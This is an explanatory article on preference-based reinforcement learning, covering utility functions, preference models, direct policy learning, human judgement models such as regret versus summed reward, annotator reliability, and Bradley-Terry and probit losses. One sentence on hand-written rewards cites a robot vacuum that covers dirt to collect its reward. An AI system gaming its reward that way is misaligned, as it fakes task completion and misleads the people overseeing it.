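# Learning a utility function, a preference relation or a policy from comparisons

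## The learning problem and the three approaches

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave from comparisons, which are judgements, usually by a person, that one of two options is better than the other. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers developed it from about 2010 onward, mainly for robots, board games and simulated control tasks, and it later became a standard way of training language models. The methods differ most in what they learn from the comparisons. Some learn a function that scores each option, some learn to predict which of two options a person will prefer, and some adjust the agent's behaviour directly.

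### States, policies and returns

A reinforcement-learning problem starts with a set of states and a set of actions. For a delivery robot in a building, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the actions might be to turn, drive forward or stop. Each action leads to a new state, often partly by chance. On a wet floor, for example, the robot may advance a metre or skid. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the present state and action. The standard model, a Markov decision process, assumes that earlier states and actions don't affect those probabilities.

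A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. One run of a policy, or part of one, produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The same policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π, written Pr_π(τ), is the probability of the initial state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that π picks the action and the probability that the action leads to the next state. The agent controls only the action probabilities, so it cannot simply choose a good trajectory.

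In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer also supplies a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Often a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy is the average return over the trajectories it might produce, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

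Two further functions help in the search. The value function gives the expected return from a state onward, if the agent follows π:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without knowing the transition dynamics.

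### Why comparisons replaced numbers

All of this depends on a reward function that somebody has to write. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng used reinforcement learning to find chemotherapy schedules for 1,000 simulated patients, each followed for six months. The state was the tumour's size and the toxicity the patient had suffered, and the action was the month's dose. They set the reward at 15 for a cure, −60 for a death, and 5, 0 or −5 for lesser changes. They made the penalty for death large because overall survival is the main outcome in most late-stage trials.

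That choice determines how many cures offset one death. Counting only cures and deaths, a treatment that cures with probability p and kills with probability q has an expected reward of 15p − 60q, which is positive only if a cure is more than four times as likely as a death. If the penalty were −600, a cure would have to be more than forty times as likely. No medical fact determines which ratio is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how different numbers would change the schedules their method found.

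Three years later, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues used the −60 as a "striking though telling example" of an arbitrary reward. They also reported that the original researchers had noticed that such numbers strongly influenced the results. This is a stronger claim than the original researchers made in their 2009 paper, where they left the question open and called for more study. But the argument for comparisons depends only on the weaker point that nobody could say why the number should be −60.

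Making death infinitely bad does not fix the problem. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) points out that an infinitely negative reward breaks the classic algorithms, so designers choose an arbitrary finite value instead. If every schedule carries some risk of death, every policy has an expected return of minus infinity, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them.

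Wirth and colleagues list three other difficulties with hand-written rewards. An agent may collect the reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up. Designers also often want the reward both to define the goal and to guide the agent towards it, and these purposes are hard to balance. Finally, when a task has several objectives, the designer must weigh them against each other, often without knowing the right weights in advance.

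It is easier for a person to compare two outcomes than to score them. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of robot football, where a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal, but it is hard to put numbers on the differences. Likewise, a doctor who would refuse to put a number on a death can often judge which of two courses of treatment went better.

However, a comparison does not show how much better the preferred option is. One can turn numerical ratings into comparisons, but one cannot recover the ratings from comparisons alone. Comparisons also still involve trade-offs. A doctor who compares a small tumour and severe side effects with a larger tumour and mild ones is weighing tumour size against side effects, but case by case and without stating a rate of exchange.

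### The problem restated

To learn from comparisons, Wirth and colleagues keep the states, actions and transition dynamics but replace the reward function with the probability ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) that the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. They use a probability because people make mistakes and contradict themselves. The agent does not observe ρ directly, only a finite set of comparisons drawn from it. A common simplification rules out ties and pairs that the expert cannot compare, so that ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 − ρ(τ₂ ≻ τ₁).

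Saying what would count as a solution takes some care. By the definition in the 2017 survey, a policy satisfies the comparison τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it makes τ₁ more probable than τ₂, that is, if Pr_π(τ₁) > Pr_π(τ₂). On its own this is too weak, because a vanishingly small difference would do. It can also be too strong, because no policy can satisfy two comparisons that contradict each other. Wirth and colleagues therefore give each comparison a loss, for example

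L(π, τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = −( Pr_π(τ₁) − Pr_π(τ₂) )

and take the weighted sum of the losses over all comparisons as the quantity to minimize. The weights could make comparisons that involve dangerous trajectories count for more. In practice every algorithm they reviewed weighted all comparisons equally.

This total loss is more useful for defining the problem than for solving it, because it contains the probabilities of whole trajectories, which depend on transition dynamics that the agent usually does not know. Practical algorithms pursue the same goal in other ways, typically in a loop. The agent runs its current policy, an expert compares some of the resulting trajectories, and the algorithm computes a new policy, which generates new trajectories to compare. Some algorithms perform these steps only once, using a fixed set of comparisons.

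### What the algorithm fits

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three approaches by what the algorithm learns from the comparisons. It can learn a utility function or a preference model, either of which serves as a surrogate for the expert's judgement, and then derive a policy from that surrogate. It can also learn a policy directly, without a surrogate.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂, then U(τ₁) should exceed U(τ₂). Often U(τ) is a sum of utilities, one for each state and action in the trajectory. The policy should then maximize the expected utility of its trajectories, which is the ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with U in place of the return. Once fitted, the function can score trajectories that no expert has seen, but any error in it carries over to the policy. Wirth and colleagues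 avoid calling it a reward function, because the estimate can shift as new comparisons arrive and need not match the expert's true values. The estimate only needs to lead to the same best policy as those values. Later researchers, working mostly with neural networks, call the same function a reward model.

A preference model takes two options and predicts which one the expert prefers, without scoring either alone. In the methods the 2017 survey puts under this heading, the options are two actions in the same state, so the model is a function C(a ≻ a′ | s). The algorithm fits it as a classifier that predicts the observed comparisons. It then combines the pairwise predictions into a ranking of the actions in each state, and the policy is to take the top-ranked action.

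An algorithm can also learn a policy directly, without fitting a utility function or a preference relation. It starts from a family of policies that differ in their parameter values, such as the settings of a robot's controller, and uses the comparisons to find the values that agree with them best. One version estimates the probability that each policy is the one the expert wants. Another has the expert compare trajectories from different policies and keeps the policies whose trajectories the expert prefers. Direct preference optimization, a 2023 method for language models, also trains a policy on comparisons without a separate utility function.

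Learning a utility function has been the most popular of the three approaches. In the 2017 survey's overview of algorithms, 11 of the 15 entries use it, two learn a preference model and two learn a policy. Some entries cover more than one paper.

### Where the division came from

The distinction between utilities and pairwise relations is older than the threefold scheme. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier adopted it in *Preference Learning* (2010) from the literature on choice and decision theory, where researchers model preferences with either utility functions or preference relations. In machine learning, an algorithm that learns a utility function must translate each comparison into a constraint on hidden scores, while one that learns a preference relation can use the comparisons directly as training examples. The predicted preferences may form a cycle, however, in which case they do not determine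 a single ranking. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier were writing about ranking in general, with search results and product recommendations among their main applications. Their problem did not involve a policy, so learning one was not a third option.

In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed preference-based policy iteration, which brought preference relations into reinforcement learning by training a model to rank the actions in each state. They saw ranking as a compromise between learning numerical utilities and learning a policy that names only the best action. An agent can choose well without numerical utilities for every action, but a single best action doesn't indicate which alternatives might be worth trying.

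Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2013 preliminary survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the existing algorithms differently, by how they get from preferences among trajectories to preferences among policies. Value-based algorithms assign numbers either to whole policies or to the actions available in a state. Relation-based algorithms compare policies with one another without assigning them values. The 2017 survey sorted algorithms by what they fit to the comparisons, which changed how some of them were grouped. It classified the five algorithms described in 2013 as follows.

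| Algorithm | Class in 2013 | Class in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference-based policy iteration | Value-based | Preference model |
| A variant that uses one comparison to update several states | Value-based | Preference model |
| Preference-based policy learning, which scores policies with a linear function | Value-based | Utility function |
| An evolutionary search that ranks policies by whose trajectories win | Relation-based | Learning a policy |
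| A Bayesian method that estimates which policy the expert wants | Relation-based | Learning a policy |

The 2013 and 2017 surveys classify preference-based policy iteration differently, though the algorithm itself had not changed. In 2013, Wirth and Fürnkranz counted it as value-based because they read each comparison between two actions as evidence about which has the higher Q-value. By the 2017 criterion it learns a preference model, because the function it fits takes a pair of actions and predicts which is preferred. The word "relation" can also mislead readers of both surveys. The relation-based algorithms of 2013 relate policies to each other, and the 2017 survey puts them under learning a policy, not under learning a preference model.

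The 2017 criterion is more useful for comparing methods, because what an algorithm fits largely determines how it can handle options that nobody has judged.

### Three routes

We can illustrate all three approaches with a small example. A robot can take one of three routes, A, B or C, from the same start to the same destination. Each route is a trajectory. People watch the robot drive two of the routes and say which they prefer. They compare every pair many times, with no ties allowed, and they do not always agree.

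| Pair | Share of judgements for the first route | Share for the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 80% | 20% |
| B against C | 70% | 30% |
| A against C | about 90% | about 10% |

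## What is compared: actions, states, trajectories and whole policies

The people in this example compared complete routes, all with the same start and destination. They could instead have judged which way the robot should turn at one junction (a comparison of actions), whether it is better placed by the lift or by the loading bay (states), or which of two controllers drives better over all the routes it might take (policies). These comparisons differ in how much the judge has to know and how much the algorithm has to infer.

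### Actions

The action comparison a₁ ≻ₛ a₂ means that action a₁ is better than action a₂ in state s. Wirth and colleagues point out that "better" can mean either that a₁ has the better immediate result or that it has the better expected long-term return, assuming the agent acts well afterwards.

Long-term comparisons leave nearly all the work to the judge, who must predict how the rest of the run would go under a good policy that the agent does not yet have. The algorithm only has to choose the most preferred action in each state and generalize to states that nobody judged.

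Short-term comparisons are easier to give but much harder to use. Suppose a robot at a junction can take a smooth corridor to a crowded hall or a bumpy ramp to an empty one. The judge prefers the corridor to the ramp and, once in the crowded hall, prefers waiting to pushing through. Let the judge's hidden rewards be 1 for the corridor, 0 for the ramp and 0 for crossing the empty hall, so the ramp route totals 0. If waiting is worth −5, the corridor route totals −4 and the ramp is better. If waiting is worth −0.5, the corridor route totals 0.5 and the corridor is better. The judge gives the same two comparisons in both cases, as long as pushing through is worse than waiting. Each comparison concerns a single state, so neither shows how the judge weighs a gain at the junction against a loss in the hall, and collecting more of them would not help.

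Fürnkranz and colleagues make long-term judgement easier by fixing a policy in advance. For each action, the agent takes that action and then follows the fixed policy, and the resulting runs are compared. This avoids the need to imagine optimal behaviour, but the result depends on the policy. For example, a narrow shortcut may be worse than a longer route if the policy drives badly, but better if it drives well. Their algorithm therefore repeats the comparisons each time the policy improves.

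### States

The state comparison s₁ ≻ s₂ means that it is better to be in s₁ than in s₂. The judge no longer has to compare actions, but still has to estimate what the agent could achieve from each state. State comparisons are more informative than action comparisons because they can relate any two states.

If the judgements are long-term, Wirth and colleagues consider it enough to find the most preferred next state and choose the action most likely to reach it. The algorithm needs the transition dynamics for this, since a ranking of states does not show which action leads where. The rule also ignores how bad the other possible outcomes are. One action might reach the best state with probability 0.6 and a terrible one otherwise, while another reliably reaches a state that is nearly as good as the best. The rule selects the first action, although a ranking does not show whether the risk is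 worth taking.

Short-term state comparisons have the same problem as short-term action comparisons. From a comparison that ranks the loading bay above the corridor, the algorithm still cannot determine whether one visit to the loading bay is better than ten to the corridor.

### Two kinds of mark in chess

Chess annotators grade both actions and states, using standard symbols that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe. There are six symbols for moves, ranging from ?? for a blunder to !! for an excellent move. A separate set for positions ranges from a decisive advantage for White, through equal chances, to a decisive advantage for Black.

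In the game they reproduce, Black was already in difficulty at move 13 and moved the queen to g6, which the annotator marked as a mistake (?). The annotator thought moving a pawn to a5 was somewhat better but still dubious (?!), since White would keep the upper hand. Capturing on c2 with the knight would have been a blunder (??), leaving Black clearly lost. The annotator thus ranks three actions in one state without estimating how many games Black would win after each.

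A position mark evaluates the whole sequence of moves that led to the position, while a move mark evaluates what can be expected from that point on. The two are correlated because good moves tend to lead to good positions. But the only move that averts immediate disaster can deserve !! and still leave the player in a poor or even lost position, so an algorithm that took every !! as a sign of a good position would learn to value some very bad ones. Similarly, a move that overlooks a checkmate can deserve a ? and still leave the player comfortably ahead.

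### Trajectories

The trajectory comparison, τ₁ ≻ τ₂, is the most widely used kind. Wirth and colleagues consider it the least demanding for the judge, who can see what happened and need not forecast anything. It is harder for the algorithm, which has to work out which steps mattered when a judge prefers one run of fifty steps to another. This is the credit assignment problem, and a later section covers methods for it.

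Formally, trajectory comparisons are also the most general kind, because a single state and action make up a trajectory of one step. An action comparison then becomes

(s, a₁) ≻ (s, a₂).

State comparisons are less straightforward, and the two surveys translate them differently. Wirth and Fürnkranz turn s₁ ≻ s₂ into

(s₁, a₁) ≻ (s₂, a₂) for every action a₁ available in s₁ and every a₂ available in s₂,

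on the grounds that the comparison holds whatever the agent does next. The 2017 survey uses

(s₁, π\*(s₁)) ≻ (s₂, a₂) for every a₂ available in s₂,

where π\* is the optimal policy. Consider a won chess position in which one legal move gives away the queen, and compare it with a level position. Under the 2013 translation, giving away the queen is preferable to the best move in the level position. That is acceptable if the judge was grading only what stood on the board, and wrong if the judge was grading the player's prospects. The 2017 translation avoids the error, but it refers to the optimal policy, which is what the algorithm is trying to find.

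Both translations also hide the difference between short-term and long-term judgement. A one-step trajectory contains nothing of what happens afterwards. If a judge prefers an action for its long-term consequences, but the algorithm scores trajectories by what happens within them, the algorithm will credit the action with an immediate benefit that it may not have. The notation covers every kind of comparison, but someone still has to tell the algorithm what the judge meant.

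### Runs that start in different places

When a state comparison becomes a trajectory comparison, the two trajectories start in different states. The same is true of clips cut from longer runs. If one robot starts beside the door and another starts at the far end of the building, a judge may prefer the first run because the robot drove better or because it had a head start. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no algorithm they knew of could deal with such comparisons.

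Wirth and Fürnkranz add a virtual start state that leads at random to one of the real ones, so that every trajectory formally begins in the same place. This simplifies the definitions, but the judge still sees one robot start from a better position than the other.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which the 2017 survey cites, already described an algorithm that learned from such comparisons. It trained agents on comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, which generally began in different states. Its utility function adds up a score for each step, so it applies to a clip that begins in any state. Christiano and colleagues also told the contractors comparing Atari clips to judge only what happened in the clip, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives or had reached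 a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip started, the contractors were to treat its play as average.

With 700 comparisons per task, agents trained this way nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, though results on seven Atari games were more mixed. So algorithms can learn from trajectories with different starts, provided that the judges ignore the starts. If they don't, the algorithm has to allow for the value of the starting state, which is one of the issues in the dispute over regret described below.

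### From trajectories to policies

The policy comparison π₁ ≻ π₂ means that one policy is better than another. The judge sees only sample trajectories from each policy, so the algorithm needs a rule for getting from trajectories to policies. With a utility function the usual rule is to compare expected utilities. Without numbers there is no average to take, and Wirth and Fürnkranz list three alternatives:

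- **Strict dominance.** π₁ is preferred if every trajectory it can produce is at least as good as every trajectory π₂ can produce.
- **Stochastic dominance.** π₁ is preferred if, for every trajectory τ, it is at least as likely as π₂ to produce something at least as good as τ.
- **Probabilistic dominance.** π₁ is preferred if a trajectory drawn from it is at least as likely to beat one drawn from π₂ as to lose to it.

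Strict dominance suits problems without chance, where each policy produces one trajectory from each start. In other problems it is too strict. If every policy gives every action some probability, no policy is preferred to any other. Probabilistic dominance is the most permissive, but it can lead to preference cycles among policies, which a later section discusses.

Fürnkranz and colleagues chose stochastic dominance and illustrated it with four outcomes. D is the best, A is the worst, and B and C lie between them. Neither B nor C is better than the other, perhaps because one is faster and the other safer. Two policies lead to these outcomes with the following probabilities.

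| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For each outcome, we add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good. The sum for B includes the probabilities of B and D but not C, since B and C are incomparable.

| | At least A | At least B | At least C | At least D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
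| First policy | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Second policy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

None of the first policy's totals is smaller than the second's, so the first policy dominates. (The original caption describes all four of its totals as larger, but the first is a tie, which the definition allows.) Neither policy strictly dominates the other, because the first sometimes produces A and the second sometimes produces D. The first policy clearly wins under probabilistic dominance. If we draw one outcome from each policy independently, the first policy's outcome is better 61% of the time, worse 10% of the time, and tied or incomparable the remaining 29%.

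Stochastic dominance can give an odd result when some outcomes are incomparable. In this example, A is the worst outcome, D is the best, and B and C lie between them but can't be compared with each other. One policy produces A half the time and D half the time, while another produces B half the time and C half the time. Both policies have a 0.5 probability of an outcome at least as good as B, and the same is true for C. The probability of an outcome at least as good as D is 0.5 for the first policy and 0 for the second. The first policy therefore dominates, although it produces the worst outcome half the time and the second never does. An additional test, the probability of any outcome better than A, would favour the second policy (1 against 0.5) and make the two policies incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues present their set of tests only as one reasonable choice.

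Fürnkranz and colleagues count a policy as optimal if no other policy dominates it. Even when dominance gives sensible answers, several policies may be optimal by this definition. They then define an action as optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there.

### Do people add up rewards or look for mistakes?

Learning a reward function from comparisons of clips requires an assumption about how people judge them. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers after them, assumed that people judge each clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge clips by regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available.

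Let V\* and Q\* be the value function and Q-function of the optimal policy. The regret of a clip is

regret = Σₜ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Each term is the expected return that the agent gave up by its choice of action, so a clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero. If chance plays no part and future rewards are not discounted, the intermediate values cancel and leave

regret = V\*(start) − ( sum of rewards + V\*(end) ).

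Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1, so that V\*(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward account predicts indifference. The first clip ends in a state with value −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends in a state with value −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first.

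Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of cars. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. Comparing the clips by summed reward favours the first, because the scrape is penalised and the crash into the wall is not yet counted, while comparing them by regret favours the second.

The two accounts agree when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They differ mainly because people judge short clips.

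To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with all scores given in dollars. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost small amounts for road surfaces and roadblocks and earned small amounts for coins. Each subject played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

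They scored each account's predictions of the comparisons by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the account gives more probability to the choices people made. Random guessing had a loss of 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for people's actual choices. Regret did better, but both accounts left most of the variation unexplained. They also checked pairs whose summed rewards differed by a fixed amount. Among these, changes in the value of the van's situation still predicted the choice, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

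The choice of account also affected what the algorithm learned. With small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward account. With larger sets, both always led to near-optimal driving. However, the summed-reward results relied on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve them. Without that batch, the summed-reward account did worse than driving at random.

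Knox and colleagues also proved that regret-based comparisons are more informative. For example, suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble loses 10 or wins w, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if w is more than 10. A judge who always picks the larger sum ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so even infinitely many comparisons would not reveal the right action. A judge who goes by regret prefers both outcomes of the gamble to safety when w is 11, and safety to both when w is 9. However, this judge must be able to recognize a good decision, which is hard in an unfamiliar task.

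The delivery game involved no chance, so the experiment could not distinguish regret from a third quantity, the change in expected return over the clip. When chance is involved, the two can differ. For example, a person who judges by regret disapproves of buying a lottery ticket even if it wins, while a person who judges by the change in expected return approves of the winning ticket. The 2022 results therefore support the claim that people take account of where a clip starts and ends, but they do not settle whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

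### Changing what people judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to base their preferences on either summed reward or regret. In the delivery game, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage summed reward, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

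| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Train people, then test them on the same task | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Train people, then test them on a new task | 10 | Significant shift | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Significant shift | Small, not significant |

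Training people to choose by regret may have failed on the new task because the calculation was tiring, as the researchers suspect, or because there was little room for improvement. Without special training, people's choices already fitted regret more closely than the choices of people trained to add up rewards fitted summed reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that regret and the change in expected return could differ. With ten people per group, neither reworded question significantly shifted people towards its target, and the one meant to encourage the change in expected return significantly shifted them towards regret. It is still unclear whether people naturally judge decisions or outcomes when luck is involved, and small changes in wording may affect which they judge.

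These effects matter for ordinary data collection. In the labelling study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which concerns robot learning, five volunteers compared clips with each clip's summed reward printed above it as a tiebreaker for hard cases. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had not told their subjects to use the displayed number either, but it still shifted their choices. The interface can matter too. In the experiment in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), each participant compared the same 25 pairs of robot trajectories in three interfaces. Some people's preferences changed with the interface, by amounts that varied considerably from person to person. The researchers advise against switching interfaces while collecting a dataset.

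If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the wrong kind of function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) identifies that function as the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available in that state. The algorithm then treats this advantage as if it were reward.

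### Which comparisons people make reliably

A basic test of reliability is to ask the same person the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They did so for 74% of the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, the gap could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction. The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their tests of the reward model.

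Dropping close calls makes the data cleaner, but it removes the cases where the judge had to make fine distinctions. Errors in those cases can also be harmful. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the comparisons used to train reward models. Reversing the clearest pairs left the learned signal largely intact, while reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed it.

Wu also ran an experiment in which fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences as they answer. It is weaker evidence about reliability than a repeated question would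 be, because participants could not see the two responses side by side when explaining their choice. Someone might miss the swap and still make the same choice if asked again.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two large datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the same person often gave quite different scores on similar prompts. This was typical of annotators, not limited to a few careless ones. The finding does not transfer directly to repeated comparisons, because the annotators gave numerical scores and similar prompts can differ in ways that justify different scores.

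The length of what people compare also matters. Christiano and colleagues found single frames much less useful than clips, and matching their results with frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. They still suspected that short clips of the game Qbert were too confusing to judge well, and their agent never got past the first level when it learned from people.

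A judgement about a long run does not always apply to a short piece of it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses 118 comparisons of whole runs in a racing game to score how well various reward functions agree with people. Scores based on segments of at least 500 time steps were close to those based on whole runs. Scores based on shorter segments were less close, presumably because the segments left out some of what people had been judging.

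With language models, the counterpart of a long trajectory is a conversation or a long answer. Most training treats a complete response as one action, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this largely removes the difference between summed reward and regret. The difference returns when people judge the parts separately. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's platform for comparing language models, where users can react to individual messages or vote for the better of two whole conversations. The paper calls these "distinct but complementary signals", though a reaction to one message is a rating, not a comparison. A conversation can contain an excellent message and still be the worse of the two, so an algorithm that uses both forms of feedback must distinguish judgments of messages from judgments of whole conversations.

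## Fitting a utility function to comparisons

Suppose we have a set of trajectory comparisons and want a utility function that agrees with them. We know only which trajectory in each pair should score higher, whereas in ordinary regression we would have a target score for each trajectory. We therefore fit the function using differences between scores.

### From features to weights

In the most common approach, as Wirth and colleagues describe it, a list of numbers called features, ψ(τ), describes each trajectory, and the utility is a weighted sum of them:

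U(τ) = θ · ψ(τ)

Fitting the function means finding the weights θ. For the delivery robot, the features might be how many minutes a run took and how often the robot bumped into something.

Say the current weights are −0.5 per minute and −2 per bump. One run took 3 minutes with one bump, so its utility is −3.5. Another took 5 minutes with no bumps, so its utility is −2.5. A judge watched both and preferred the faster one. The utility difference d is the preferred run's utility minus the other's, and we can calculate it directly from the features:

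d = θ · (ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)) = (−0.5)(3 − 5) + (−2)(1 − 0) = −1

Since d is negative, the current weights put the two runs in the wrong order. A loss function converts d into a penalty, and the algorithm changes the weights to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons.

The simplest way to change the weights is to add a small multiple of the feature difference, a rule that Wirth and colleagues found in a method for robot arms. The faster run took two fewer minutes and had one more bump, so the feature difference is (−2, 1). Adding a tenth of it changes the weights to −0.7 per minute and −1.9 per bump. Time now matters more and bumps matter less, and d has risen from −1 to −0.5. But this rule keeps widening the gap between two runs even after their order is right, whereas most methods use a loss that levels off.

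### Loss functions and mistakes

An obvious loss is the number of comparisons that the weights get wrong. It is hard to minimize because a small change in the weights usually doesn't alter the count, and so doesn't indicate which direction to move them. The loss also counts a near miss the same as a gross error.

The ranking support vector machine, which many of the early systems used, has a hinge loss instead:

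L = max(0, 1 − d)

A pair costs nothing if the preferred trajectory wins by at least 1. A narrow win of 0.5 costs 0.5, and the wrong order in our example (d = −1) costs 2. The algorithm could meet any margin by scaling up all the weights, so it also penalizes large weights and minimizes

½‖θ‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − dᵢ).

If a judge makes a mistake, there may be no weights that satisfy that comparison along with the others. The algorithm then adds a penalty proportional to the violation. The larger C is, the more the algorithm will distort the weights to avoid such penalties. The formula doesn't account for how likely a mistake is.

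The alternatives start from a likelihood, which is the probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ given the utility difference. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the observed comparisons most probable, which is the same as minimizing the sum of −log P. In the Bradley-Terry model the likelihood is a logistic function:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The judge is equally likely to choose either trajectory when d is 0. Mistakes become rarer as the gap widens but never impossible. During fitting, each comparison moves the weights in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so an answer the model already predicted with 99% probability moves them very little.

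The Gaussian or probit likelihood comes from a slightly different story. The judge perceives each trajectory's utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ and picks whichever seems better. This gives

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ( d / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For moderate gaps it is hard to tell from the Bradley-Terry model, but it is much less forgiving of gross mistakes. Suppose we scale both so that a gap of one unit produces 80% agreement. At a gap of five units, a mistake has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under the Bradley-Terry model and about 1 in 78,000 under the Gaussian one. A single careless answer about an obvious pair will therefore pull the Gaussian fit further off course.

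People sometimes give careless answers to obvious questions, for instance by pressing the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues used the logistic form but assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the probability of a mistake never falls below 5%.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), proposed a piecewise likelihood with a threshold δ:

- P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 if d > δ
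- P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = ½ + d/(2δ) if d lies between −δ and δ
- P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 0 if d < −δ

The judge never errs when the gap exceeds δ, and below it the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line to 50%. Nobody knows δ in advance. If it were the same for every comparison, one abnormally large mistake could stop the algorithm from finding a utility function that fits everything else. Akrour and colleagues therefore let δ vary from one comparison to the next, with every value between 0 and an upper limit M equally likely. Averaging over those values gives

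P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = ½ + (d / 2M)(1 + ln(M / |d|)) for |d| up to M.

With M = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives 67% and a gap of 0.5 gives 92%. The curve is S-shaped, much like the Gaussian one. M has the same units as the utility, so a designer can set it by deciding how large a gap a judge might still get wrong. If the designer sets M too low, the judge may make a mistake at a gap larger than M. The model gives such a mistake probability zero, so a single one rules out the true utility function, however many other comparisons support it.

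### Fitting the three routes

In the example of the robot's three routes, people preferred A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C about 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the utility difference equals the logarithm of the odds:

U(A) − U(B) = ln(80/20) = 1.39

U(B) − U(C) = ln(70/30) = 0.85

If we set U(C) to 0, then U(B) is 0.85 and U(A) is 2.23. We haven't yet used the third pair, A and C, so we can use it to check the fit. A utility gap of 2.23 implies that people will prefer A to C 90.3% of the time, which agrees with the observed percentage. If people had preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no three utilities would have reproduced all three percentages, and the best fit would only have approximated them.

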